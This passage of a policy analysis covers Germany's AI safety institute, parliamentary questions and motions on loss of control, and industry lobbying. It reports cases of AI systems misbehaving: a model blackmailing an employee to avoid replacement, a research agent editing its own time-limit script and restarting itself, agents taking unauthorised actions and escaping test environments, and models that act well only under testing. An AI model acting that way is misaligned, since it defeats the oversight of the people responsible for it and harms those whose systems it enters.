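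The British institute illustrates his point. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it can't compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe, and developers can stop cooperating at any time. Wählisch adds that an institute this dependent on developers may not get the next model if it criticises a company too sharply. The company can also mention in its reports that a government tested the model, without saying what the testers found or whether they were satisfied with its response.

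It is hard to satisfy Wählisch as well as Pralle and colleagues. Suppose the institute tests an unreleased model in confidence and finds that it can take over a common type of infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. Under Pralle and colleagues' proposed rule, the institute could tell the BSI about the flaw in the pump without naming the model. The BSI could then warn hospitals, and the manufacturer could fix the software, making patients safer without revealing the developer's secret.

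But the model might find such flaws in nearly every medical device the testers try. Fixing them one at a time would take years, so it would be more sensible to improve the model's safeguards or release it later. If the developer refuses, only the AI Office has powers to act against it, and the Office would need to know which model is involved. This is the case where identifying the model matters most, but a rule that allows only general findings would prevent the institute from naming it to the AI Office.

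AISI Deutschland could adapt a practice from security research for its contracts with developers. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the manufacturer privately and set a date, often 90 days away, after which they will publish. Under the institute's contracts, ordinary results would stay confidential. If a result crossed a threshold agreed in advance, the developer would have until the planned release to deal with it, and after that the institute would inform the AI Office. The contract could also require a developer that advertises the German test to publish a summary that the institute has approved.

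Some developers would refuse to sign an agreement that lets the institute share its worst findings with the AI Office, and the institute would then learn nothing about their unreleased models. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because providers of models with systemic risk already have to assess those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can also demand access to a model on its own authority. An honest developer would therefore mostly be agreeing that the institute may tell the AI Office what the developer should already have told it. If a developer would take part only on the condition that the worst findings stay secret forever, its participation would be of little use to the government.

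Once there is a route, outsiders could also check whether anyone uses it. Wählisch suggests counting how often a test led a company to change its model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. The institute could publish totals even where the cases are secret. These totals would be a better measure than the number of papers, though companies will rarely admit that they changed a model because of a German test.

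### The case for a state-owned company

Bitkom, KIRA, and Pralle and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI all favour a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. KIRA and Pralle and colleagues want to model it on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has this legal form and funds risky research projects. Lawyers call this arrangement "formal privatisation", meaning that the task remains with the state and only the organisation that carries it out follows private law.

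The main reason is pay. A federal agency has to follow the public sector's pay scales. A state-owned company has more freedom, but it is normally subject to the *Besserstellungsverbot*, which forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. A tester who would earn 100,000 euros in a federal agency and has an offer of 300,000 from an AI company might accept 200,000 to work for the public good. The institute couldn't offer her that as an agency, or as a GmbH bound by this rule.

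The plan needs a law as well as a company. SPRIND has been a GmbH since 2019, but the law that loosened the rules for it dates from 2023. Section 5 lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, because it has to conclude contracts quickly in competitive fields.

The same law also lets SPRIND manage 30 percent of its annual federal allocation itself and carry it into later years. Federal money is normally tied to one financial year, and an agency can lose what it hasn't spent by December. Under the same rule, an institute with 75 million euros a year could carry over 22.5 million. If a new model appeared in November and made the planned tests pointless, the institute could keep that money and design better tests in the spring.

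Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company quickly and the Bundestag to pass a law afterwards. The law would create the exemption from the pay rule and, in the medium term, give the institute access to classified information. KIRA asks for the same things in its June 2026 entry in the lobbying register. Access to classified information matters because the intelligence services may know which attackers already use which models, and without that knowledge testers have to guess what to look for.

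The KI-MIG took about ten months from its first public draft to taking effect. If a law for the institute took as long, under this order of events the company would have to hire its founding team on ordinary pay, even though Bitkom considers that team's quality decisive.

The often cited British model also complicates the case for a GmbH, because UK AISI manages to pay well although it is part of a ministry. Pralle and colleagues concede that a GmbH doesn't bring these freedoms by itself, and they leave open whether a body under public law could have them too. The institute most needs a statute that contains the exemptions, and the choice of a GmbH looks secondary.

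A GmbH would protect the institute's independence less than its advocates sometimes suggest. As the only shareholder, the federal government would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. These powers would keep the institute accountable, but they would also allow a minister to put pressure on it. For example, a digital minister who had just announced a contract with an AI company might press the institute to change a finding that the company's model is easy to misuse. The articles of association, the company's internal rulebook, could let ministers choose what the institute studies but forbid them to interfere with the results, although company law does not require this.

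No statute created the American AI Safety Institute or UK AISI, and both have had their mandates changed. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and gave it a mission that stressed national security, innovation and competitiveness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to UK AISI's mandate in 15 months. AISI Deutschland also rests on a government decision, so a later government could turn it into an arm of industrial policy without a new law from the Bundestag. A statute would at least make such a change slow and public. Wählisch also calls for stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

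Limited liability also matters because it caps, in principle, what the federal government would have to pay if the institute damaged someone else's systems. The cap does not protect the owners of those systems. Testing frontier models can cause such damage. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A German institute will therefore need strict limits on its own tests.

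### 60 million or 75 million a year

Bitkom asks for at least 100 million euros for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. Fox and Leicht suggested around 60 million a year. The proposals are closer than these figures make them look, because both use Britain as their benchmark. Fox and Leicht put the British budget at about 60 million euros a year in March 2025. Bitkom put it at more than 76 million in June 2026, which matches the 66 million pounds that Pralle and colleagues report.

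Bitkom's plan would cost at least 325 million euros over five years (100 + 3 × 75), and funding at KIRA's level would cost 300 million (5 × 60). The difference hardly matters because the institute has no published budget.

Either sum would be large for German AI spending. The higher one is more than half of the AI funding Agora could clearly identify in the 2026 core budget, though it is small by the standards of the companies whose models the institute is supposed to test.

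The same budget might also buy less in Berlin than in London. According to Bitkom, UK AISI has more than 250 employees, which works out to roughly 300,000 euros per person for all expenses. But UK AISI also has preferential access to the British government's computing resources. If the German institute has to rent computing power, it will have less left for staff. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which reports that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment (making models do what people intend) has also risen by 45 percent since 2023.

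Bitkom attaches an unusual condition to its demand, which is that the government release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires top experts. This would keep a weak institute from hiring whoever is available, a real danger when an agency has to spend its budget by December. It could also lead to a deadlock if experts won't join until the institute has the money.

Bitkom proposes starting with one person, a technical head with an international reputation who can persuade others to join. In Britain, the prime minister personally helped recruit the first experts, and the team took shape within eleven weeks. In Germany, the government still hadn't named a director almost six months after the National Security Council's decision. It could pay a director's salary without first deciding between 60 and 75 million.

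### Where the second phase should be

The choice of Berlin applies only to the first phase. Saarland's bid for Saarbrücken rests on its cluster of research institutes, including the DFKI and CISPA, and its minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly by covering the rent for a while. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag campaigned for Dresden and Darmstadt. The BSI has its headquarters in Bonn.

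Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, because the institute will have to brief ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material, and because they expect a capital to attract staff more easily. The government moved the headquarters of the foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. An argument against Berlin is that Germany customarily spreads federal institutions across the country, which helps regions such as Saarland that are losing older industries.

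That is a fair aim for regional policy, but it does little to show where people will test models well. A second site for technical work would be possible, since testers spend most of their time at computers rather than with ministers. But the institute already draws its staff from two agencies, and a third location would make it harder to run. Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, made strictly on the merits, and that his state would try again in the second phase.

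## How do the government and the Bundestag treat the risk of losing control of AI?

The federal government treats loss of control as a subject for research and for European rules. In July 2025 it told the Bundestag that it planned no national rules for AI models, and in October 2026 it again pointed to existing European ones. Some members of parliament want the government to do more. Karl Lauterbach of the SPD called for slower development of new models in September 2026, and the Greens tabled a motion for binding safety requirements that November. The AfD had raised the subject more than a year earlier in a Kleine Anfrage, a written question to the government.

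### Thirty questions about AI that resists control

Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) asked the government 30 questions on behalf of the AfD in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht*. They relied on news reports about two experiments.

In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company and threatened to reveal an employee's private affairs to stop him from switching it off. The MPs wrote that it acted to protect itself in 84 percent of the scenarios. Anthropic had limited the model to threatening the employee or accepting its replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an assistant in a real office would blackmail someone.

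The other experiment involved "AI Scientist", a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI that uses language models to carry out research. It got around a time limit by editing the script that set it, and it restarted itself. The MPs called this self-modification, but the program had changed only that script and had not retrained the language model behind it. Both cases are still relevant to loss of control, because in each one a program worked around a limit that people had set.

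Among other things, the MPs asked whether the government would:

- prevent models already in use from becoming uncontrollable because they protect themselves
- forbid or punish unauthorised changes that models make to code
- set up a central body to test self-modifying systems
- require special approval for systems that develop humanlike autonomy
- pause the development of self-modifying AI until laws and ethical rules were in place

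The MPs asked about a pause but did not demand one. The demands in their preface included more money for research on AI that is safe by design, better-equipped market surveillance authorities and national guidelines on self-modifying systems.

They also wrote that AI systems operating without adequate control could affect data protection and personality rights in particular. They did not mention extinction or any other catastrophe. Although their questions were about machines that resist being switched off, the harms they named were close to the concerns of the Data Ethics Commission.

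### What the government conceded, denied and left open

The digital ministry replied within two weeks on behalf of the whole government. The Bundesregierung (2025) said it had no further information on the Claude tests and that it learned about such models from various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, to which Antonio Krüger had contributed. That report covers loss of control and records wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. The government did not say which of those experts it found convincing.

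The government gave its clearest refusal in a joint answer to four questions, including those on self-protecting models and a pause. It wrote that the AI Act already regulates models and that the AI Office supervises their providers. The AI Office must also watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose AI models and report on them to the member states. The government planned no national rules in addition to the Act.

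The government's answer partly makes sense. A German pause would have bound only developers in Germany, hardly any of whom worked on frontier models, while work in California continued. But it also left Germany relying on Brussels both to notice a dangerous model and to act against it, and the government didn't say what it wanted Brussels to do.

The MPs had also asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks before new models were approved. The government explained that GPAI models need no approval. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must notify the Commission, and the EU code of practice also provides for outside evaluations of such models.

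The government's one real concession was that the BSI needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems effectively. It said it was considering a change to the BSI's governing law alongside the KI-MIG.

Nine of the 30 questions got the same answer in whole or in part, that the KI-MIG would settle which authorities were responsible and that the ministries were still discussing the draft. One of the nine was how the AI Act classifies a system that can change its own code. The answer left this open, although a company that wanted to sell such a system would have needed to know.

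The government also did not say how much of the 2025 and 2026 budgets would go to AI safety research, because neither budget was final. It reported that interdisciplinary research on safe and ethically responsible AI received about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024. Another 50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which do such research among other things. The figures do not show how much of this money went to work on loss of control.

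The MPs asked whether the government would make "sandboxing" mandatory for experimental AI, to stop autonomous functions from spreading out of control. In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment that a program shouldn't be able to leave. The government didn't answer the question. It replied in a single sentence that the AI Act regulates *Reallabore* (regulatory sandboxes), which don't have to isolate anything. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

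The answer on critical infrastructure had a similar gap. The MPs asked how the government would keep self-modifying AI from affecting such infrastructure, and the government pointed to the AI Act's strict requirements for AI used there. Those requirements would cover a program that a waterworks installs to control its pumps, but not an agent that breaks in from outside.

The government described the AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations as a rate per second, but it is a total for the whole of a model's training. The mistake suggests that the ministry was short of technical staff, or at least of time.

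### What had changed by October 2026

In October 2026, after the government had founded AISI Deutschland, the AfD asked about Mythos and the limits of large language models. At the end of the month, the government answered several parliamentary questions about AI. The table compares these answers with its reply of July 2025.

| Subject | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model in question | No further information on the tests of Claude Opus 4 | In contact with Anthropic about Mythos; no tests of its own |
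| Who assesses frontier models | The AI Office and international scientists | Also AISI Deutschland, which the government wants to expand |
| Rules for models | The AI Act; no national rules planned | Existing European rules; support for common safety standards |
| Overview of the risks | The AI Office watches for unforeseen risks | Continuous monitoring; no separate report on generative AI |
| Money | Open until the budgets are final | Long-term funding of the institute still open |

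The biggest change is that the government now wants to assess models itself. In 2025 it had described the international network planned in Seoul as open to research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes, an interpretation that suited Germany because it had no institute. In 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, the government was developing the ability to analyse advanced models independently. Its view of who should make the rules had hardly changed.

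The government also declined to plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI. That is defensible, because an international report already exists and the few German officials who could write a national one are the same people who should be testing models.

The case for a report on loss of control rests on the example of cybersecurity, where the BSI publishes a situation report every year. In November 2026 it rated the threat to IT security as "tense to critical" for the first time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026). The rating is crude, but MPs can compare it with the previous year's and ask the minister what he has done about it. They have nothing comparable for loss of control. If a test showed that a model behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested, the finding might never appear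 in a report on IT security, because no attack had taken place.

A short annual chapter by AISI Deutschland on what the international findings mean for Germany would cost much less than a full report. It would also require the ministries to agree on a common view, which "continuous monitoring" does not.

Another of the October answers dealt with AI that writes software for federal agencies. According to mobiFlip, the government views these coding assistants positively because they can speed up development and improve quality. Its standard purchasing terms do not require suppliers to label AI-written code. The federal IT service provider has extra contract clauses for sensitive software, and staff are supposed to be trained before using the assistants.

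This is also a problem of control, though a more ordinary one than a machine that resists being switched off. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a popular coding model has been leaving the same weakness in login pages for two years. An agency with records of which programs contain the model's code could check those first instead of having to check every program.

### Wildberger, Dobrindt and Merz

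Digital minister Karsten Wildberger has addressed the incidents of 2026 more directly than the written answers did. After an OpenAI agent accessed a government statistics portal connected with Australia's health system, he told the BBC it was "very worrying", according to WNOZ's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, a dpa report. In mid-September he called for international rules and said the risks had to be recognised and contained early. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) adds that he saw AI development in Germany as a way to secure prosperity and competitiveness.

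Earlier in the year, Wildberger had warned against Europe becoming the world champion in regulating. The two positions are consistent if he wants international rules for frontier models and fewer European rules for German factories. However, international rules would have little to build on. In its 2025 reply, the government listed many declarations and a voluntary G7 code for developers, but only one text that is binding under international law, the Council of Europe's AI convention. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were among its signatories in September 2024. China, the other country besides the United States with leading frontier developers, is not a member of the Council of Europe.

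Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt talks about AI mainly as a race and as a source of cyberattacks. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newswav's *Minister* reports that Dobrindt responded that the world was in an AI race and that it helped to be able to shape the technology. Otherwise, he said, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims". When the BSI presented its situation report in November, he said there was less and less time to close known security holes before someone attacked. On the same day, the European Commission confirmed that attackers had used AI against it.

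Dobrindt worries that Germany could lose control over its access to AI. "Loss of control" usually refers to the fear that nobody will control the AI itself, including the country that wins the race. Germany should speed up if falling behind is the main danger, but if the race itself makes developers careless, a faster German developer would add one more careless participant.

Irene Mihalic, a senior member of the Green group, said in September that the state could not leave the risks to AI companies. Her reason, according to wallstreet-online's *Grüne sehen große Defizite bei KI-Regulierung in Deutschland*, was that the companies were in a race worth billions and were not living up to their responsibility to society.

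Chancellor Friedrich Merz chaired the meeting at which the National Security Council decided to found AISI Deutschland. dpa-AFX reports that the council also discussed the Middle East and laws on supplies in a crisis that day. In his speech about the regulatory "corset" two months earlier, Merz was talking about industrial AI. In these statements, as the press reported them, none of the three men mentions superintelligence or extinction.

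### Should Germany ask others to slow down?

The Greens requested a debate on AI safety in the Bundestag in September 2026. Mihalic justified the request by pointing to urgent warnings from IT specialists and scientists in the preceding weeks, and to incidents involving AI agents that several companies had reported. She wanted the government to present an "AI protection plan" soon.

Lauterbach, a former health minister who chairs the Bundestag's research committee, called in the debate for slower development of new models. He argued that within two years at the latest, AI would do most of the work of developing AI. A few days earlier, Deutschlandfunk had quoted his other worries, including that AI could soon develop substances harmful to health or attack financial markets. He did not think self-regulation by the companies would be enough.

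His forecast about AI development is uncertain, but an example shows the reason for concern. Suppose a developer's AI agents propose 10,000 changes a day to the next model, and 50 engineers can each check 20 of them properly. Together, the engineers can check 1,000 changes, or 10 percent. The company can hire more engineers, let other AI systems do the checking, or slow down by accepting fewer changes. It will be reluctant to slow down if its competitors don't.

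Germany has few ways to bring about a slowdown. It could press for one in international talks or ask the AI Office to use its powers over models in the EU. In the same speech, Lauterbach warned that Germany would run into "brutal dependence" if it didn't catch up in AI. A slowdown at the frontier would make it easier for Germany to catch up, and American and Chinese negotiators would notice that. A German call for a slowdown would be more convincing if the government also offered something, such as open inspection of its own AI projects.

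Thomas Jarzombek (CDU), a state secretary in the digital ministry, also spoke in the debate. He wanted more focus on making it easier to found AI companies, and he supported global safety standards. He said AISI Deutschland should be "a squad" that could also help and defend, rather than a classic authority. The BSI already defends systems against attacks, which is a different job from testing models.

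dpa's short summaries of the other speeches show how differently the groups understood the subject. Franziska Brantner (Greens) wanted an oversight body that could deal with the companies as an equal, and rules on liability. She referred to models that had escaped from test environments and entered other people's systems. Tobias Ebenberger (AfD), one of the MPs behind the questions of 2025, said that nobody could want an artificial superintelligence that had taken on a life of its own. Sonja Lemke (Left) insisted on payment for authors whose works companies use to train AI.

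Ebenberger's sentence is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open the disputed question of what a government should give up, and how much, to prevent such an AI.

The research committee returned to the subject in October with an expert session on AI safety in the age of AI agents, announced in the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026). In 2020, the Bundestag's study commission had still set aside AI with human-level abilities.

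### The Greens' safety motion

The Greens set out their demands in a motion called "Strengthening AI safety" (*KI-Sicherheit stärken*, 21/8810), a week after operators had taken many websites offline as a precaution because of a critical flaw in the programming language PHP. *Nach PHP-Sicherheitslücke* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) quotes Rebecca Lenhard, the digital policy spokeswoman and a co-author of the motion, as saying that AI could help attackers find and exploit such flaws ever faster. More broadly, she argued that companies should no longer be solely responsible for the safety of the AI systems they develop.

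The Bundestag first debated the motion on 13 November 2026 and then referred it to its committees, with the digital committee in the lead. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the Greens want the government to:

- give the BSI more staff, money and technology
- turn AISI Deutschland into a capable, independent testing body
- help authorities, companies and operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-related risks, for example with emergency plans
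- create binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for systems that improve themselves or other AI systems
- examine how people could interrupt such systems in an emergency and shut them down safely
- make the investigation of serious incidents mandatory and its results transparent
- hold providers and their executives liable
- work for common safety standards and independent oversight in Europe and worldwide

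The German government could begin on the first three by itself, given the money. The others are harder.

**Self-improving systems.** A law on self-improving systems would need a threshold so that it doesn't treat a spam filter that learns from yesterday's messages like a frontier model. It could apply, for example, when a system changes its own abilities, permissions or safeguards, or those of another AI system, without human approval. Even so, if Lauterbach's forecast is right, a rule on AI that develops other AI would cover most frontier developers within two years. The Greens may want that, but it would make the rule one of the most important in the AI economy, and developers would dispute its wording in detail.

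The AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or something similar. That is enough for a machine in a factory. But if an AI agent running a city's water pumps begins to ignore instructions, switching it off may also stop the pumps, unless someone can run them by hand and has practised doing so. Operators can prepare for this without new research.

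If the agent has copied itself to rented servers in three other countries, switching off the waterworks' computer won't stop it. The operator would need the cloud companies to find and delete the copies. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The Greens are therefore right to ask the government to examine how shutdown could work before it writes a shutdown duty into law.

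**Incident investigations.** Providers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the public doesn't automatically see those reports. A mandatory public account of an escape would let other developers learn from it and check their own test environments. It could also reveal an unfixed vulnerability to attackers, so the rule would need to allow a delay until the vulnerability is fixed.

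**Executive liability.** Lenhard thinks that "whoever causes damage must be liable for it", including the heads of the big AI companies. An executive can pay for far less damage than her company can, so victims would gain little money from this. The rule would instead make the person who decides on a release bear some of the risk. Most of these executives live in the United States, where enforcing a German judgment against them would require an American court's help. The rule would be easier to enforce against managers in Europe, but they run few of the big AI companies.

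Konstantin von Notz, another Green MP, said the incidents of the preceding weeks had shown how urgent political action was, and that the government now had to act on its announcements. The motion will probably fail, because the CDU/CSU and the SPD have a majority. It could still have some effect if the coalition takes up individual points, such as expanding the BSI, which the government said in 2025 it wanted to strengthen.

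### The Greens' motion on AI companies

Four months before the safety motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026) set out how the Greens want Europe to build more AI of its own. It too started from the US order against Anthropic, which it called a wake-up call for Europe, and concluded, much as Dobrindt did, that Europe should not depend entirely on a few foreign providers.

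The motion contains 15 demands, many with several parts. The Greens want the EU to provide at least 100 billion euros over the next few years for AI and the digital technologies it needs. They also want the state to become an important early customer for European and open-source AI. Companies would get approval for regulatory sandboxes within four weeks, and small firms would get a voucher for AI applications if their staff complete a short course. The government would have to list Germany's digital dependencies, especially those of public authorities and critical infrastructure, and set binding timetables for reducing the critical ones.

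Much of the Greens' position resembles the government's AI plan of November 2026. Like the government, they see Germany's best chance in smaller, specialised models for industry. They go further on workers' rights. They want employees to have a binding say where AI directs work, rates performance or prepares personnel decisions. They also want the government to check whether AI shifts income from wages to capital.

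None of the 15 demands in the Greens' motion concerns loss of control. The motion's discussion of risk covers discrimination, disinformation, faulty automated decisions, data protection, and AI's energy and water use. The Greens also refer to an earlier proposal to clarify that Germany's equal treatment law applies to fully and partly automated decisions. This would help, for example, a woman whom a hiring program ranks lower because of a career gap after having a child.

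The Greens link the two aims by arguing that trustworthy AI sells better. In the July motion, they call strong protection of fundamental rights a possible advantage for Europe as a business location. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz et al., 2025) had already combined faster implementation of the AI Act with support for innovation in October 2025.

That is plausible for products whose buyers bear the consequences of a fault. A hospital has good reason to pay more for an independently tested diagnostic tool. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because if a model escapes from its developer's test environment, the damage falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for preventing it. Binding rules are more important for this risk, and the Greens asked for them in November.

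The two motions are mostly compatible because they affect different companies. Small industrial models are unlikely to escape human control, so strict rules for autonomous and self-improving systems would apply mainly to American and Chinese developers, while the vouchers would go to German start-ups.

Open-source AI creates a conflict between reducing dependence on foreign providers and keeping control of AI. In July the Greens wanted Germany to work for stronger open-source models at EU level, because such models reduce dependence on individual providers. The US government cut Germany off from Anthropic's models, but no government can do this with a model that German companies have already downloaded. For the same reason, no one can shut such a model down centrally if it turns out to be dangerous. The Greens could resolve this conflict by supporting open models only up to a certain level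 of capability, and the institute they want to expand could run tests to determine that level.

### Where the five groups stand

The AfD's record is the most uneven. In 2025 its MPs wanted national guidelines for self-modifying AI and better-equipped authorities. On 12 June 2026 the Bundestag debated an AfD motion for a "national departure" to the top of the digital world (Hausding 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*). The day before, the Bundestag had passed the KI-MIG, which the AfD had rejected in committee, partly because of bureaucracy. The AfD can consistently want both more AI and better control of it, but its objection to bureaucracy is harder to reconcile with its call for better-equipped authorities, which cost money and produce paperwork.

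The AfD has also asked about the state's current use of AI in official decisions. The Bundesregierung answered in *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026). In its questions, the AfD referred to the coalition agreement, in which the CDU, CSU and SPD promise to modernise the administration comprehensively.

The Left concentrates on present harms. In March 2026, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues called in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* for the Bundestag to take the social risks of AI applications seriously. In the preface to a Kleine Anfrage, which the Bundestag printed with the government's answer in November 2025, the Left rejected the idea that technical solutions are neutral. It argued that training data often carry prejudices and that AI systems regularly reinforce discrimination against already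 disadvantaged groups. The Left did not use this argument to call for stricter human oversight of frontier models, but the argument supports that too, because a caseworker who believes the computer is neutral will be slower to notice when a more capable system goes wrong.

The table includes statements by individual politicians, which do not bind their parliamentary groups. The main example is Lauterbach's call for a slowdown, since his party, the SPD, supports a government that has not adopted one. The positions listed for the CDU/CSU come largely from its members in the government.

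| Group | Loss of control | Present harms | Binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDU/CSU (governing) | Wildberger calls the incidents worrying; AISI Deutschland is to assess models | Voted for the KI-MIG in committee | International rules for AI risks; lighter EU rules for industry |
| SPD (governing) | Lauterbach wants slower development of new models | Voted for the KI-MIG in committee | Lauterbach considers self-regulation insufficient |
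| AfD | Asked about a pause in 2025; Ebenberger rejects a superintelligence beyond human control | Asks about data protection and AI in official decisions | Wanted national guidelines in 2025; voted against the KI-MIG in committee |
| Greens | Requirements for autonomous and self-improving systems; study of emergency shutdown | Equal treatment, data protection, a say for employees | Yes, including liability for executives; voted against the KI-MIG in committee because they wanted stronger supervision |
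| Left | Little emphasis; concentrates on applications | Discrimination, social risks, payment for authors | Abstained on the KI-MIG in committee; doubted the independence of its supervisory chamber |

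## What do the industry associations want?

Germany's manufacturing associations want lighter EU rules for AI in machines and other products. Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband, which represent digital and AI companies, also want relief for their members. In addition, they have asked the government to spend much more on AI and to make its own assessment of how dangerous frontier models are. The testing companies, which would lose business if the rules for products were relaxed, oppose much of that relief.

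### Who the associations represent

Bitkom has more than 2,000 member companies, of which 82 percent have their headquarters in Germany and 7 percent in the United States. These percentages don't reflect company size, and Bitkom says its members include almost all the major global companies in the sector. It therefore probably represents both businesses that sell frontier models and many more that buy them.

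The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) represents over 600 AI companies, many of which build on other developers' models.

The BDI is the umbrella group for German industry, and its members are associations such as the VDMA (mechanical engineering) and the ZVEI (electrical and digital industry). Companies in both sectors build AI into machines, robots and control systems, and they pay for the tests these products need. The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) represents the companies that carry out such tests. Its *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, states that it judges the reform from the testing bodies' point of view.

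### Bitkom's paper on artificial general intelligence

In July 2026, Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (also available in English as *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*) called on the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Following the International AI Safety Report, Bitkom defines AGI as an AI model or system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bitkom considers it plausible, though not certain, that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. It bases this view on four kinds of evidence and concedes weaknesses in each.

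| Evidence | What it suggests | Weakness that Bitkom concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of several thousand AI researchers, published in early 2024 | 25 percent chance of AGI by the early 2030s, 50 percent by the 2040s | Short-term progress has repeatedly surprised the respondents, and some of their answers contradict each other |
| Heads of AI companies and leading researchers | AGI within two to ten years | Vested interests, self-selection and no common definition |
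| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | 50 percent chance by early 2033, as of July 2026 | Forecasters select themselves, and nobody has independently checked their knowledge of AI |
| Trends in computing power, data and software tasks | Computing power and data can keep growing until at least 2030; AI completes ever longer tasks | Progress in algorithms is the hardest part to predict |

The survey's combined forecasts contradict each other by almost 70 years. Taken together, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Forecasts that depend this much on the wording of the question can't support a precise date.

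The four kinds of evidence also overlap. Metaculus forecasters read the same trend studies and interviews with chief executives as everyone else, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

On the other hand, the survey's and Metaculus's definitions include physical abilities, which makes them more demanding than Bitkom's. AGI in Bitkom's sense could therefore arrive before the dates in the table.

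The strongest trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long a professional would need for them. According to Bitkom, the length of these tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, models could complete half of all 40-hour tasks within a year. Bitkom cites a METR estimate that this might be enough to make AI developers ten times as productive, which would speed up AI research.

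In May 2026, METR put the best model it had tested at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes about 1.3 doublings, or four months at the faster rate and nine at the slower one, so Bitkom's one-year forecast holds at either rate. But METR said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it might not be able to confirm that a model had reached 40 hours.

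It is less certain that the trend in software extends to all cognitive work. It is easy to train a model to write better programs because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but nobody can check so quickly whether a model has negotiated a good contract. Bitkom reports that METR found similar growth in fields such as mathematics and autonomous driving, but from different starting levels.

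### The risks and the six recommendations

Bitkom expects AGI to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but much faster. It names the four dangers it wants AISI Deutschland to study, from cyberattacks to mass manipulation, and adds the targeted manipulation of important decision-makers. It also worries about dependence. After the US order of June 2026 barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, the company switched both off completely for a time. Bitkom thinks a country that controlled AGI could gain lasting economic and military dominance.

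It makes six recommendations to the federal government:

1. **Build AI data centres much faster**, with quicker permits and special development zones. Bitkom cites studies by KIRA and Deloitte that found an investment gap of tens of billions of euros, even without training a frontier model in Germany.
2. **Attract more venture capital.** German AI start-ups received 13.2 billion euros between 2013 and 2024, which is 2.8 percent of the American total.
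3. **Make data easier to use**, mainly by reforming the EU's data protection law. Bitkom reports that 69 percent of German companies say data protection makes it hard to train models on enough good data.
4. **Spend more public money on AI and buy more of it.** Bitkom counts just over 1 billion euros for AI in a federal budget of 555 billion, leaving out military AI.
5. **Train and recruit specialists**, through university places, further training and faster immigration procedures.
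6. **Build up the government's own expertise**, through AISI Deutschland and more staff in the ministries. British officials estimate that at least 150 people across their government work solely on AI policy, not counting UK AISI's technical staff.

Bitkom also wants the government's AI taskforce, or a similar body, to take charge of the big strategic questions about AGI. It wanted first steps before the end of 2026. The targets the taskforce set in November cover data centres and start-ups but not AGI.

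### Does an uncertain forecast justify a national priority?

Bitkom argues that AGI is likely enough to plan for, and that ignoring it would be incompatible with a "prudent and epistemically sound approach". This much is convincing. AGI would change so much that even someone who puts the chance of it arriving by 2040 at only 10 percent should want a plan, just as homeowners insure against fire at far lower odds.

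But that argument doesn't establish which measures to take, or whether they should come before defence or pensions. Bitkom answers that its measures would be worth having even if AGI took much longer, because they would also help with weak growth and technological dependence. That makes them safer to adopt, but it also means the forecast adds little to the case for them. Bitkom had already published demands on data centres and AI start-up financing in 2025, without relying on AGI to justify them.

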